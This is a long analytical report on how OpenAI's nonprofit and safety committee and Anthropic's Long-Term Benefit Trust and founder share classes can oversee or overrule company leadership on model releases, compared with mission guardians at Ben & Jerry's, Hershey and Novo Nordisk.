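For most of the first year, Kolter was the only director who sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's. Two financial executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July 2026, and Not For Private Gain points out that both run companies that are OpenAI customers. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined only the Foundation's board on September 9, which met a requirement for a second nonprofit-only director about seven weeks before the deadline. He also serves on the SSC and attends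 the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

Christiano wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members took the risk of losing control of AI. He also wrote that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining. He said people should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but the SSC has so far given them little to verify.

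Two independent directors can raise concerns, but they can't outvote nine. California's memorandum requires OpenAI to give notice before it materially changes the SSC's authority. It doesn't require notice of changes to the committee's membership, apart from the rule that keeps the committee's chair off the company's board. If the SSC blocked an important model for months, directors who disagreed might find it easier to change the committee's members than its powers.

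The overlap does have an advantage, because directors who also sit on the company's board are less likely to learn of a launch from social media, as two directors did with ChatGPT. They will also have met the executives and suppliers whose support the 2023 board lacked. A few more nonprofit-only directors with Kolter's right to attend the company's board meetings would keep much of this benefit with less loss of independence.

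The Foundation's oversight of the company may depend as much on staff as on votes. The SSC's members work part-time, and in September Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly for grants and general operations. At the trial, Taylor called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Musk's lawyer emphasized the late hiring in his closing argument, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

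Taylor may only have meant that the company employs the safety researchers, which is true. But a committee without its own analysts has to rely on the company's own tests and reports. If the SSC is short of help, the Foundation already has the right to get more. The memorandum obliges the company to supply the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides.

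### Judging the first year

In October 2026, a year after the agreement, critics concluded in *OpenAI Report Card* that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. They also listed conflicts of interest. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares. Altman personally held stakes worth over $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI.

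These holdings weaken the company's claim that its board is independent, though they don't prove that anyone made a bad decision about safety. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, and the board itself decides who qualifies. Every director except Altman passes the narrow test of not working for OpenAI.

The report card is less reliable on the mission. It accuses OpenAI of quietly dropping safety from its mission statement during the restructuring, citing Gioino (2026), *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the versions year by year and found that the safety wording disappeared in the version for 2024. The restructuring didn't close until October 2025. The attorneys general also required the nonprofit to keep the mission in its certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private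 Gain, a critic of the deal, rates OpenAI as compliant on this point. The change in wording may reflect OpenAI's priorities, but it didn't alter the directors' legal duties.

The report card's more serious complaint is that OpenAI dissolved four safety teams in roughly two years, including the Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face incident. A team's work may continue if the company moves its researchers elsewhere, but the SSC depends on these people for information, and each reorganization makes it harder for part-time directors to know whom to ask.

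In 2025 OpenAI described its new structure as the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. The design does give the Foundation legal rights that few companies grant to anyone, but it was too early to judge the results. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain reviewed each of the 20 commitments. It judged OpenAI compliant with five, presumed it compliant with eight more for which the evidence was not public, and found it potentially noncompliant with three: basing safety decisions on the mission alone, giving the Foundation enough resources, and having a majority of independent directors.

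Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law expert at Loyola Law School, takes a middle position. She told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than the earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mostly have handed out grants. But she also said that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", and that companies have to publish so little that outsiders can hardly tell how well they are governed. This lack of disclosure explains much of the disagreement. OpenAI could settle a good part of it by publishing the SSC's contract and a list of the releases it has delayed and why. Both would fit in the annual public report on the mission that the memorandum already requires.

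Government investigators may get answers sooner. California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face incident, and in October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The planned stock market listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, as ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported that month. In September Altman ruled out going public that year. He said it would be ill-advised "given everything happening with safety" and that the company felt no pressure to hurry. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, Garfinkle (2026) took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether it was easier to talk about an apocalyptic future than about present problems. In November Brockman said he expected OpenAI to be ready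 to go public in 2027, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*.

A listing wouldn't automatically end the Foundation's control. The Foundation would keep its right to appoint directors as long as it held the Class N shares, and it could refuse to approve new shares that carry votes on directors. But selling new shares would dilute its 26 percent stake. If that stake fell to 20 percent, the other shareholders would need about 83 percent of their own votes to remove a director, instead of 90 percent. The company would also gain thousands of shareholders who had never agreed to treat their money as a donation.

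OpenAI will have to make its filing public at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. Investors will want to know who can stop the company from selling its main product, so the filing may finally have to explain how far the SSC's approval right goes.

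## Who can overrule whom at Anthropic as a listed company?

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors. Seven co-founders elect the other three and hold a bare majority of the votes on most shareholder matters. If the employees vote with them, the founders can also override the trust. People who bought shares in the offering can't overrule anyone unless the founders disagree.

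### The 2023 design

When Anthropic explained the trust in 2023, it began with the harm a company can do to people outside it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with the company over harm to them, but the general public can't. A public benefit corporation's directors may consider the public's interests, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic therefore created a trust to act as a different kind of shareholder. Its five members would have no financial interest in the company and would elect some of its directors.

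Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped design the trust for Anthropic, compare this in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* to the way hospital boards renew themselves. They say trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive before appointing a new trustee. Trustees may also ask the company for any information reasonably suited to their purpose, but it can refuse to protect customers' secrets or avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

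The trust was meant to gain power gradually, electing one of five directors at first, then two, then a majority of three within four years, as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. Anthropic reasoned that a young company works best with few people involved in decisions, and that checks matter more as its effects on society grow. It wanted trustees to deal with long-range questions, such as whether executives had good reasons to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first. It did not expect them to intervene in everyday business.

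Anthropic included a failsafe provision because the design was an experiment. Normally, any important change to the trustees' powers needed the consent of both the trustees and the shareholders. Until the trust could elect a majority of the board, the board could consent in place of the shareholders. Under the failsafe, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rose as the trust gained power.

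The company's charter gave the trust some further protection. According to *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, a commentary on an earlier version of the charter, changing the rules on the trust took a special shareholder vote and the support of at least 75 percent of the board. On a board of five, that means four directors, so once the trust had elected three, at least two of the trust's directors would have had to agree to a change. But the trust also had its own founding agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

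This gap lasted until just before the listing. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found nothing in the charter then in force that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special shares into ordinary ones required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several share classes. The writer concluded that the failsafe had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret in early October 2026.

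### Who the trustees are, and the empty seats

Of the first five trustees, Neil Buddy Shah, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson ran charities. Jason Matheny headed RAND, a policy research institute, and Paul Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center. Matheny left in December 2023. Christiano left in April 2024 for a government post, and is now on OpenAI's safety committee. Two of the trust's five seats then stayed empty until Richard Fontaine joined in June 2025.

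The trust's membership changed again in 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined, but he was no longer a trustee by October. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined in the summer. Kahn (2026) reported the latest appointment, of the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs, less than a week before Anthropic published its prospectus. After that appointment, one seat was empty and Shah, the chair, was the only original trustee remaining.

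The trust's expertise has shifted as well. Fontaine runs a national security think tank, and Stubbs belongs to a group of scientists who advise the government on security (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The prospectus still lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended fields, but unlike Christiano, none of the four made a career in it. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body, "not an AI safety body". Trustees mainly judge people, and Bernanke has seen first-hand what happens when a whole industry misjudges its risks. Still, without an AI safety specialist, the trustees will find it harder to tell when a director is too easily reassured.

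The trust has also been slow to fill its places on the company's board, which had grown to seven seats by 2026. In April it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, which gave it a majority of four. In May one of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned, presumably over a conflict of interest, according to loops. His departure ended the trust's majority after little more than a month and left three directors chosen by the trust and three by the shareholders. The charter in force before the listing let the chief executive break a tie. The seat was still empty when Anthropic published its prospectus in late October.

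### Five classes of shares

The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking shareholders to give its founders collective control of most corporate votes. The founders had little chance of keeping control otherwise. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, chief executive Dario Amodei owned only about 2 percent of the company, one of the smallest stakes of any founder-chief executive taking a company public in recent decades.

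The structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) separates votes from money almost completely.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent in total |
| N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| T | The trust (a single share) | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
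| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (a single share) | No | 50.1 percent on general matters, including the other three directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

The Founder LLC belongs to Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, points out that Mann is not an owner, though Anthropic says people can still fairly call him a co-founder.

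Issuing more shares cannot dilute the founders' 50.1 percent. Lichtenberg puts each founder's holding at about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. On that estimate, the seven founders together own roughly 9 percent of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, but this would not reduce their control, because a founder could give away 98 percent of his or her shares and keep an equal say in how the group votes.

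Some of the votes attached to donated shares may stay with Anthropic's leadership. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) found two irrevocable proxies, filed with Anthropic's prospectus, that let Dario Amodei vote shares belonging to charities. The company's own Public Benefit Fund doesn't affect control, because its 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, are all non-voting Class N stock.

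Outside investors gave up a board seat in the process. Anthropic created it in 2023 for a director elected by its newer investors, to give them a direct voice on the board "into the future". Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital held the seat before the listing and was still a director when Anthropic published the prospectus. But the founders' share now decides every election that the trust doesn't, so she or her successor will need the founders' support.

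### How founders and employees can override the trust

Mowshowitz read the prospectus to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, but not alone. Public shareholders never have more than 49.9 percent of the general vote, so they cannot overrule the trust without the founders. In 2023 the power to overrule the trust belonged to a supermajority of shareholders, most of whom would have been investors, but it now depends mainly on people who work at Anthropic.

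*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that employees' Class E shares let them vote on specified protections. Rijo reports that employees lose these shares if they go to work for a competitor. This stops a rival's staff from voting on Anthropic's safeguards, but it also excludes people who left for another lab because they thought Anthropic had become careless.

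Employees can also restrain the trust without abolishing any of its powers. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, explains that one of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. If the trust wants to appoint a designated director, or dismiss one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to an employee vote.

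This rule matters because the board has seven members. The trust can freely choose three directors, and the founders choose three. The designated director breaks any tie between the two groups, so in a serious dispute the employees might choose who controls the board. Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so Nasdaq doesn't require it to have an independent nominating committee. If founders or their allies sat on the nominating committee, they could leave the decision on any designated director they disliked to the employees.

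The employees' vote could help or hurt safety. Many of them joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and they may notice a dangerous shortcut before any trustee does. But they also own shares and work for the founders. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to quit to reverse the board's decision in 2023, while Anthropic's staff would only have to vote. They would be choosing between trustees most of them have probably never met and executives they see every week.

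A majority of the remaining founders makes decisions about the Class F share, so founders who leave do not automatically hand power to the public. A majority is four founders while all seven are there, but only two if three are left. If those three included both Amodeis, the siblings could decide every vote between them. If neither side has a majority of the founders, their 50.1 percent of the vote splits in the same proportion as the Class A votes. If 60 percent of the Class A votes favor a proposal, it then passes with 60 percent overall.

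The Class F share disappears once at least five of the seven founders have been out of the Founder LLC for 90 days. The Class A shareholders would then elect the three directors whom the founders now choose. The trust's share has no end date, so the trust would still elect four, and Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic from then on. The trust might be in a stronger position than today, because any remaining founders would have lost their majority of the votes. But it would face public shareholders who could elect directors for the first time.

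### If the trust wants to stop a release

Suppose the trustees believe a new model is too dangerous, and the executives want to release it next week. The trustees first have to know about the release. They can ask for information, and Anthropic must notify them in advance of certain major steps. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares, presumably so that the trust's directors can object. Selling customers access to a model on Anthropic's own servers is a different kind of transaction, so the trustees may have to ask the right questions to learn about it.

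The trustees can't halt a model release themselves, so they have to persuade other people to act. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says the trust can stop company decisions, but it can do so only indirectly. As Popular AI points out, Anthropic's prospectus denies that the trust has any authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees can advise the directors they elected, and four of the seven directors could order the executives to wait. But directors have to use their own judgment, and one who thinks the model is safe has no duty to vote the way a trustee wants.

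If the directors refuse, the trust can replace them. Three of the four replacements are straightforward, but the fourth may go to an employee vote, and without that seat the trust has only three votes out of seven. On paper, the trust wins if all four of its seats are filled, its nominees agree with it, and the employees don't side with management. It loses if one of its seats is empty and the chief executive can still break ties, as he could before the listing.

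Even if the trust could eventually overrule management, it might do so too late to stop a release. A lab can release a model in an afternoon, while finding a qualified director willing to join during a dispute could easily take weeks. The trust's best chance is to threaten removals early enough for the directors to demand a delay, which requires knowing the company's plans well. Management may also hold back voluntarily, as it did when it delayed training its next model in November 2026, but then the trust has nothing to overrule.

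The board also might not vote on the release at all. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker he didn't think he had seen an explicit requirement that such decisions go to the board. A board can legally overrule its executives without one, but if nobody has to bring it a release decision, the directors may learn of the decision only after the launch. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release directly, but its members belong to a board that mostly overlaps with the company's. Anthropic's trustees are more independent of the company but cannot halt a release themselves.

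### If outside shareholders want faster growth

The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years as a listed company asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. Investors may well get impatient, but if they wanted Anthropic to spend less on safety and release models sooner, they would lose any vote on it as long as most of the founders opposed them. Anthropic's prospectus warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally can't affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

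Few investors seem to mind when a company has more than one class of shares. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had such a structure. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. These figures don't prove that founder control makes companies better, because the most promising companies are also the ones whose founders can insist on it.

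Shareholders can still sell, and a falling share price would hurt employees, who also own shares. Shareholders can also sue over the directors' balancing duty, and the listing cut the stake they need to do so from 2 percent of the company, about $30 billion at the offer price, to $2 million. A fund can now much more easily sue directors for neglecting returns, but a wealthy critic can also buy enough shares to sue them for neglecting the public.

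Suppliers can put pressure on Anthropic more effectively through financing terms than through votes. Rijo found that Google could tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the public version, so outsiders can't tell how fast the company has to grow to get the money. The chipmaker Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash for the equipment it leases to Anthropic. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, but those issued during what the contract calls a breach period carry 13 percent.

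The listing eased some of this pressure. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion of shares, which halved the $20 billion in conditional financing that Anthropic could still request from Google. With the cash from the listing, Anthropic can do without the remaining $10 billion much more easily than it could have a year earlier. Broadcom bought about $1 billion of shares, so it is now a part-owner of Anthropic as well as its supplier and potential lender.

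The founders may want to move fast even without shareholder pressure, though, since the business plan Mowshowitz describes already depends on outpacing rivals. If the founders and shareholders both want to move fast, rules that protect the founders from shareholders will not slow the company down. Only the trust could object, and the previous conflict shows that doing so takes many steps.

### If the founders want to change the trust

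The founders might come to believe that the trustees are incompetent, too cautious, or in the way. The easiest solution would be to persuade the trustees to agree to a change. If the trustees refused, the founders would have to win over the employees. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders would then prevail even if the trust and the public shareholders objected.

The trust still has some defenses, but they depend on which document the founders want to rewrite. Under Delaware law, a company's board must approve a charter change before shareholders vote on it. Four directors loyal to the trust could block the change, and the trust might replace any who wavered, subject to the rule about the designated director. The trust agreement is a separate contract, so the founders could try to weaken the trustees there without going through the board. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation* raises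 the same concern, and this risk makes the agreement more important than the charter.

Much would also depend on how the founders presented the change. Employees who would never vote to abolish the trust might accept a longer notice period before it can remove a director, or a narrower right to information. Either change could cripple the trust in an emergency, yet a founder could sincerely describe both as routine, and several thousand busy employees would need a careful lawyer to explain the danger.

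The trustees could respond by going public. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, ends with a commentary from the trust, so the trustees already have a regular place to speak. But the company publishes the report, so a trust that wanted to warn the public about the founders would be better off with its own website and lawyers.

### Is the design sound?

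The best argument for the design is that it protects safety decisions from people who want quick returns. An activist fund can't win seats on Anthropic's board by buying shares, and no bidder can take the company over without the founders' agreement. Unusually, most of the board answers to trustees who own no shares, so a three-month delay costs those trustees nothing. If the same delay cut the share price by 10 percent, it would cost each founder about $2 billion, or $400 million counting only the fifth they haven't pledged to give away.

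The founders' control also protects the trust from other shareholders. Without the Class F share, a large enough group of investors might eventually have gathered the votes to use the failsafe. Now they also need the support of the founders, who created the trust and have promoted it for years. But this protection depends on the founders' commitment, and the trust is supposed to matter most if that commitment fades.

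Critics complained for years about the secrecy around Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected mainly that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust on terms nobody outside could read, so Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything its shareholders disliked. That objection was fair when it was made, but it needs updating because Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements with its prospectus on October 26, 2026, three years after it announced the trust. Founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but public shareholders can't do so on their own.

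The trust's independence from Anthropic is harder to assess. The company chose the first trustees, and trustees have chosen all the later ones after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' part in the initial selection could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called choosing five people to oversee such consequential decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Almost all of the first trustees have left, which weakens the founders' personal influence. But a trustee on a one-year term who wants to stay has a reason to get along with colleagues who may be close to the company.

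The founders' concentrated power is the more serious weakness. Four people can decide most shareholder votes at a company worth $1.5 trillion, and two of them may be the siblings who hold its top jobs. The structure relies on these four remaining more careful than the market. They may do so, but they also set the release schedule, signed the computing contracts and believe that Anthropic must stay at the frontier. A check on Anthropic is of little use unless it can restrain the founders, and this one can do so only as long as employees don't side with them.

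Anthropic could close some of the gaps easily, without taking votes away from the founders. It could require a board vote before it releases any model above a stated level of danger, and give the trustees the same test results as the directors. The trust could fill its vacancies within a fixed period, say 60 days, and keep a list of candidates ready.

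## Can mission guardians who answer to nobody do harm?

Most critics of Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's nonprofit expect the guardians to do too little. Because the guardians know the company needs money and like its founders, they may allow one risky release after another. Fried and Reiter agree this could happen, but they think guardians may also do too much, hurting both the investors and the mission.

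Fried and Reiter argue that mission guardians lack the checks that keep ordinary directors in line. Shareholders can vote out a director who wastes their money, and they often pay directors partly in shares. Guardians choose their own successors, and nobody can pay them by results because nobody can measure how much humanity has benefited. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals", meaning they act on behalf of others but have no boss. This freedom lets guardians refuse a profitable but dangerous release. It also means nobody can correct them if they misread the mission, pursue it in a hopeless way, or use the company for a cause of their own.

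Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that combine profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission can seriously conflict with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic, and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which has by far the longest record.

### Ben & Jerry's from 2000 to 2020

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield started Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in the late 1970s and used it to campaign for progressive causes. By 1999 the company's share price had fallen nearly 50 percent from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods company Unilever bought it. To win over Ben & Jerry's board, Unilever agreed to an unusual arrangement in which it would fill only two of the eleven seats. Independent directors would fill the other nine and elect their own successors, and Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of them asked it to.

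The independent directors had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and for the "essential integrity of the brand". They could block any use of the trademark that they reasonably thought inconsistent with it. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations. The agreement did not provide a good way to settle decisions that involved both the directors' responsibilities and Unilever's, such as where to sell the ice cream.

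The two sides kept their disagreements private for about twenty years. In 2008, by the directors' account, the chief executive wanted to close a factory that was important to the economy of Waterbury, Vermont. The directors objected, and Unilever kept it open. Ben & Jerry's also kept campaigning. *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025) reports that in 2017 it stopped serving two scoops of the same flavor in Australia because the country had not legalized same-sex marriage.

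### The decision on Israel

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under license since the late 1980s, and also sold it in the West Bank. In July 2021 the independent directors, led by their chair, Anuradha Mittal, decided over Unilever's objections not to renew his license when it expired at the end of 2022. The announcement said that selling ice cream in occupied territory was inconsistent with the company's values. The chief executive added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", and the directors publicly disowned that promise.

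At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever investments, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by giving him everything he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank indefinitely, including rights to the brand's Hebrew name. The directors had tried to drop him as a licensee, but he no longer needed a license. Fortune (2022) reported that they voted 5 to 2 to sue Unilever, with Unilever's two appointees opposed. A judge refused to block the deal, and the two sides settled that December. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups, but a dispute over the settlement and over statements about Gaza led to a second lawsuit in 2024.

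In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum limited Ben & Jerry's independent directors to nine years, including years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining three resigned rather than sign a new code of conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that this left only two directors, both linked to Magnum or Unilever.

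In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed most of the former directors' claims, finding that their powers did not include suing on the company's behalf (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). Within a week Ben & Jerry's had named three new independent directors and signaled that it would replace its charitable foundation. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*) that the appointments were improper, while a company spokeswoman said they followed the merger agreement.

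### Who did the damage?

Fried and Reiter call the result "double trouble", because the directors hurt Unilever's investors and also got the opposite of what they wanted. The directors did hurt investors, but how much is uncertain. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but it also published disappointing results then, and a news report that Fried and Reiter cite links the fall to rising commodity prices. The lawsuits and divestments certainly cost Unilever something, but nobody has separated their effect from that of the disappointing results and commodity prices.

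If the directors had done nothing, Zinger would have gone on selling in the West Bank anyway. They did lose the chance to stop him later, but that loss is smaller than it first appears. Unilever gave him the rights, and if the directors had owned the trademarks themselves, they could have let his license lapse. The directors' lack of power therefore matters as much in this case as their lack of supervision. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power, or may have cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

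The directors' motives are also in dispute. Fried and Reiter argue that the company's historical mission covered causes like sustainable farming and charity, and that a boycott did not meet the charter's "nonpartisan" requirement. But the mission statement that van den Hoek quotes also includes supporting "nonviolent ways to achieve peace and justice", which a director could sincerely have read as covering the West Bank.

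Magnum has since accused Mittal of abusive behavior and of steering about $350,000 from the brand's foundation to a nonprofit she founded. Her lawyers say Magnum is trying to intimidate her because she supports Palestinian rights, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Both sides are fighting a lawsuit, so neither account is neutral. Fried discloses that he was also involved, as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

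### The comparison with OpenAI

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the OpenAI board's failed dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023. In their view, the directors acted at least partly out of concern for safety and nearly wiped out the investors' stakes. Altman then returned, while Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom they count among the more safety-minded researchers, eventually left to start competing companies. OpenAI may have become less safe as a result.

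The OpenAI case fits less well. The directors frightened investors for a week and put their money at risk, but did them no lasting harm, since the company was later worth about ten times as much. The law firm that investigated the dismissal concluded that worries about product safety had not caused it. If the directors were mainly trying to replace a chief executive they didn't trust, they failed, but it is harder to say that they achieved the opposite of their mission.

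Fried and Reiter reply that the motive hardly matters, because directors chosen by people with money at stake would probably have avoided both disasters. They are probably right that such a board would have called Microsoft first. But it might also have kept a chief executive it distrusted as long as the company was growing, which is the danger the nonprofit was meant to prevent.

### How much can two failures prove?

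Ben & Jerry's guardians lasted about 21 years before their first public breakdown, and OpenAI's lasted almost five. That averages one breakdown every 13 years, but with only two events, the true rate could easily be a small fraction of that or more than double it. There is also no comparison group. Ordinary boards, which shareholders elect, sometimes destroy enormous value too, as when AOL merged with Time Warner. Showing that guardians are worse would require counting the disasters under both kinds of board.

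The two quiet decades at Ben & Jerry's are evidence that guardians and a profit-seeking owner can get along. Van den Hoek attributes them more to luck than to good design, because nobody negotiating in 2000 could have foreseen a fight over the West Bank. Fried and Reiter don't expect OpenAI's present guardians to cause another crisis soon, but they think the risk will grow as new people take over and face unforeseen questions. A board that picks its own successors can drift from its founders' intentions, just as a company can.

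### Which protections lasted

Van den Hoek studied the same company and viewed its independent board more favorably. The directors' right to choose their own successors protected the mission much better than Unilever's contractual promises did. After the purchase, Unilever owned the company it had made those promises to, so hardly anyone was left to enforce them. For example, Unilever had agreed to consult the directors before replacing the chief executive, but in 2025 they accused it of removing David Stever without consulting them. Unilever denies that it forced him out. But for 25 years it couldn't choose the independent directors, and they stayed independent enough to sue it twice.

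Van den Hoek expected this protection to survive the spin-off, but Magnum emptied the seats within weeks by changing the rules on who was eligible to serve. It didn't claim a right to dismiss directors. The directors' side replies in Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026) that the parent may remove an independent director only when a majority of the independent directors request it in writing. The judge has allowed the former directors to challenge the new eligibility rules, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), so they may yet win on this point.

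Even if removed guardians win in court, they will have been out of office for a year or more. Founders who want guardians to last should therefore prevent the company from changing who can serve, and give the guardians their own right to sue and the money to do it.

### Companies that foundations own

Self-appointed guardians control some very successful companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the directors of Novo Nordisk, the Danish drugmaker. A charitable trust that supports a school holds about 80 percent of the votes at Hershey, the American chocolate maker. Both companies also have outside shareholders, and neither has had a fight like the one at Ben & Jerry's.

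Fried and Reiter attribute the difference to the guardians' goals. Hershey's trustees have a duty to keep the school funded. Novo Nordisk's foundation exists to give the company a stable base and to support medical research and other good causes, all of which is easier when the company makes money. OpenAI's nonprofit may have to stop a dangerous product, however much it would earn.

| Company | Guardians | Must the mission sometimes reduce profit? | Can others override the guardians? |
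|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's | Independent directors | Yes | Not under the 2000 agreement, but Magnum forced them out |
| OpenAI | The nonprofit's board | Yes, perhaps by a great deal | Investors can remove some company directors but can't replace them |
| Anthropic | The trustees | Yes, perhaps by a great deal | Yes, if the founders and employees agree |
| Hershey | A school's trustees | Rarely | No |
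| Novo Nordisk | A foundation's board | Rarely | No |

The studies of foundation-owned companies that McDonnell and Rozenshtein reviewed are good evidence that a business can prosper without shareholders in charge. But they provide little evidence about whether guardians would give up profit for safety, because these foundations seldom need to.

Even guardians who want profit can cost investors money. In 2002 Hershey's trustees announced that they would sell the company, then gave up after Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to protect the local community. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff found in 2008 that the shares gained over 25 percent relative to the market when the trustees announced the sale, and lost nearly 12 percent when they abandoned it. Part of the gain was the premium that any buyer would have paid, but investors thought the company was worth more without the trust.

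OpenAI's nonprofit now looks a little more like Novo Nordisk's foundation, because its stake in the company gives it a reason to want profit. That should reassure investors but worry anyone counting on the nonprofit's directors to stop a dangerous model.

### Insulation or accountability

Fried and Reiter prefer to guard against guardians who do too much with a failsafe provision like the one Anthropic adopted in 2023. They accept that it also makes guardians more likely to do too little. But they expect investors to use it mainly against unreasonable guardians, and to hold back when humanity is in danger, if only for fear of public anger or government action.

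This is plausible when everyone can see the danger, but less convincing when the risk is poorly understood. Suppose halting a release would cost shareholders $50 billion, while a disaster would wipe out the company's entire $1.5 trillion value and cost the public another $16 trillion. Shareholders who care only about money would support the halt if they put the chance of disaster above 3.3 percent (50 ÷ 1,500). Counting everyone's losses, the halt is worthwhile above about 0.3 percent (50 ÷ 17,500). If the chance is 1 percent, the guardians are right to halt the release, but the shareholders have a financial reason to remove them.

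The failsafe provision would be useful if the guardians had badly overestimated the risk and the true chance was 1 in 100,000. But when the evidence is thin, nobody can tell whether they have made that mistake, and the shareholders have $50 billion at stake.

Writing in May 2026, before Anthropic published its trust agreement, Fried and Reiter assumed that investors could remove the guardians on their own. Outside shareholders actually need the founders' support to do this, so they have less protection than Fried and Reiter thought.

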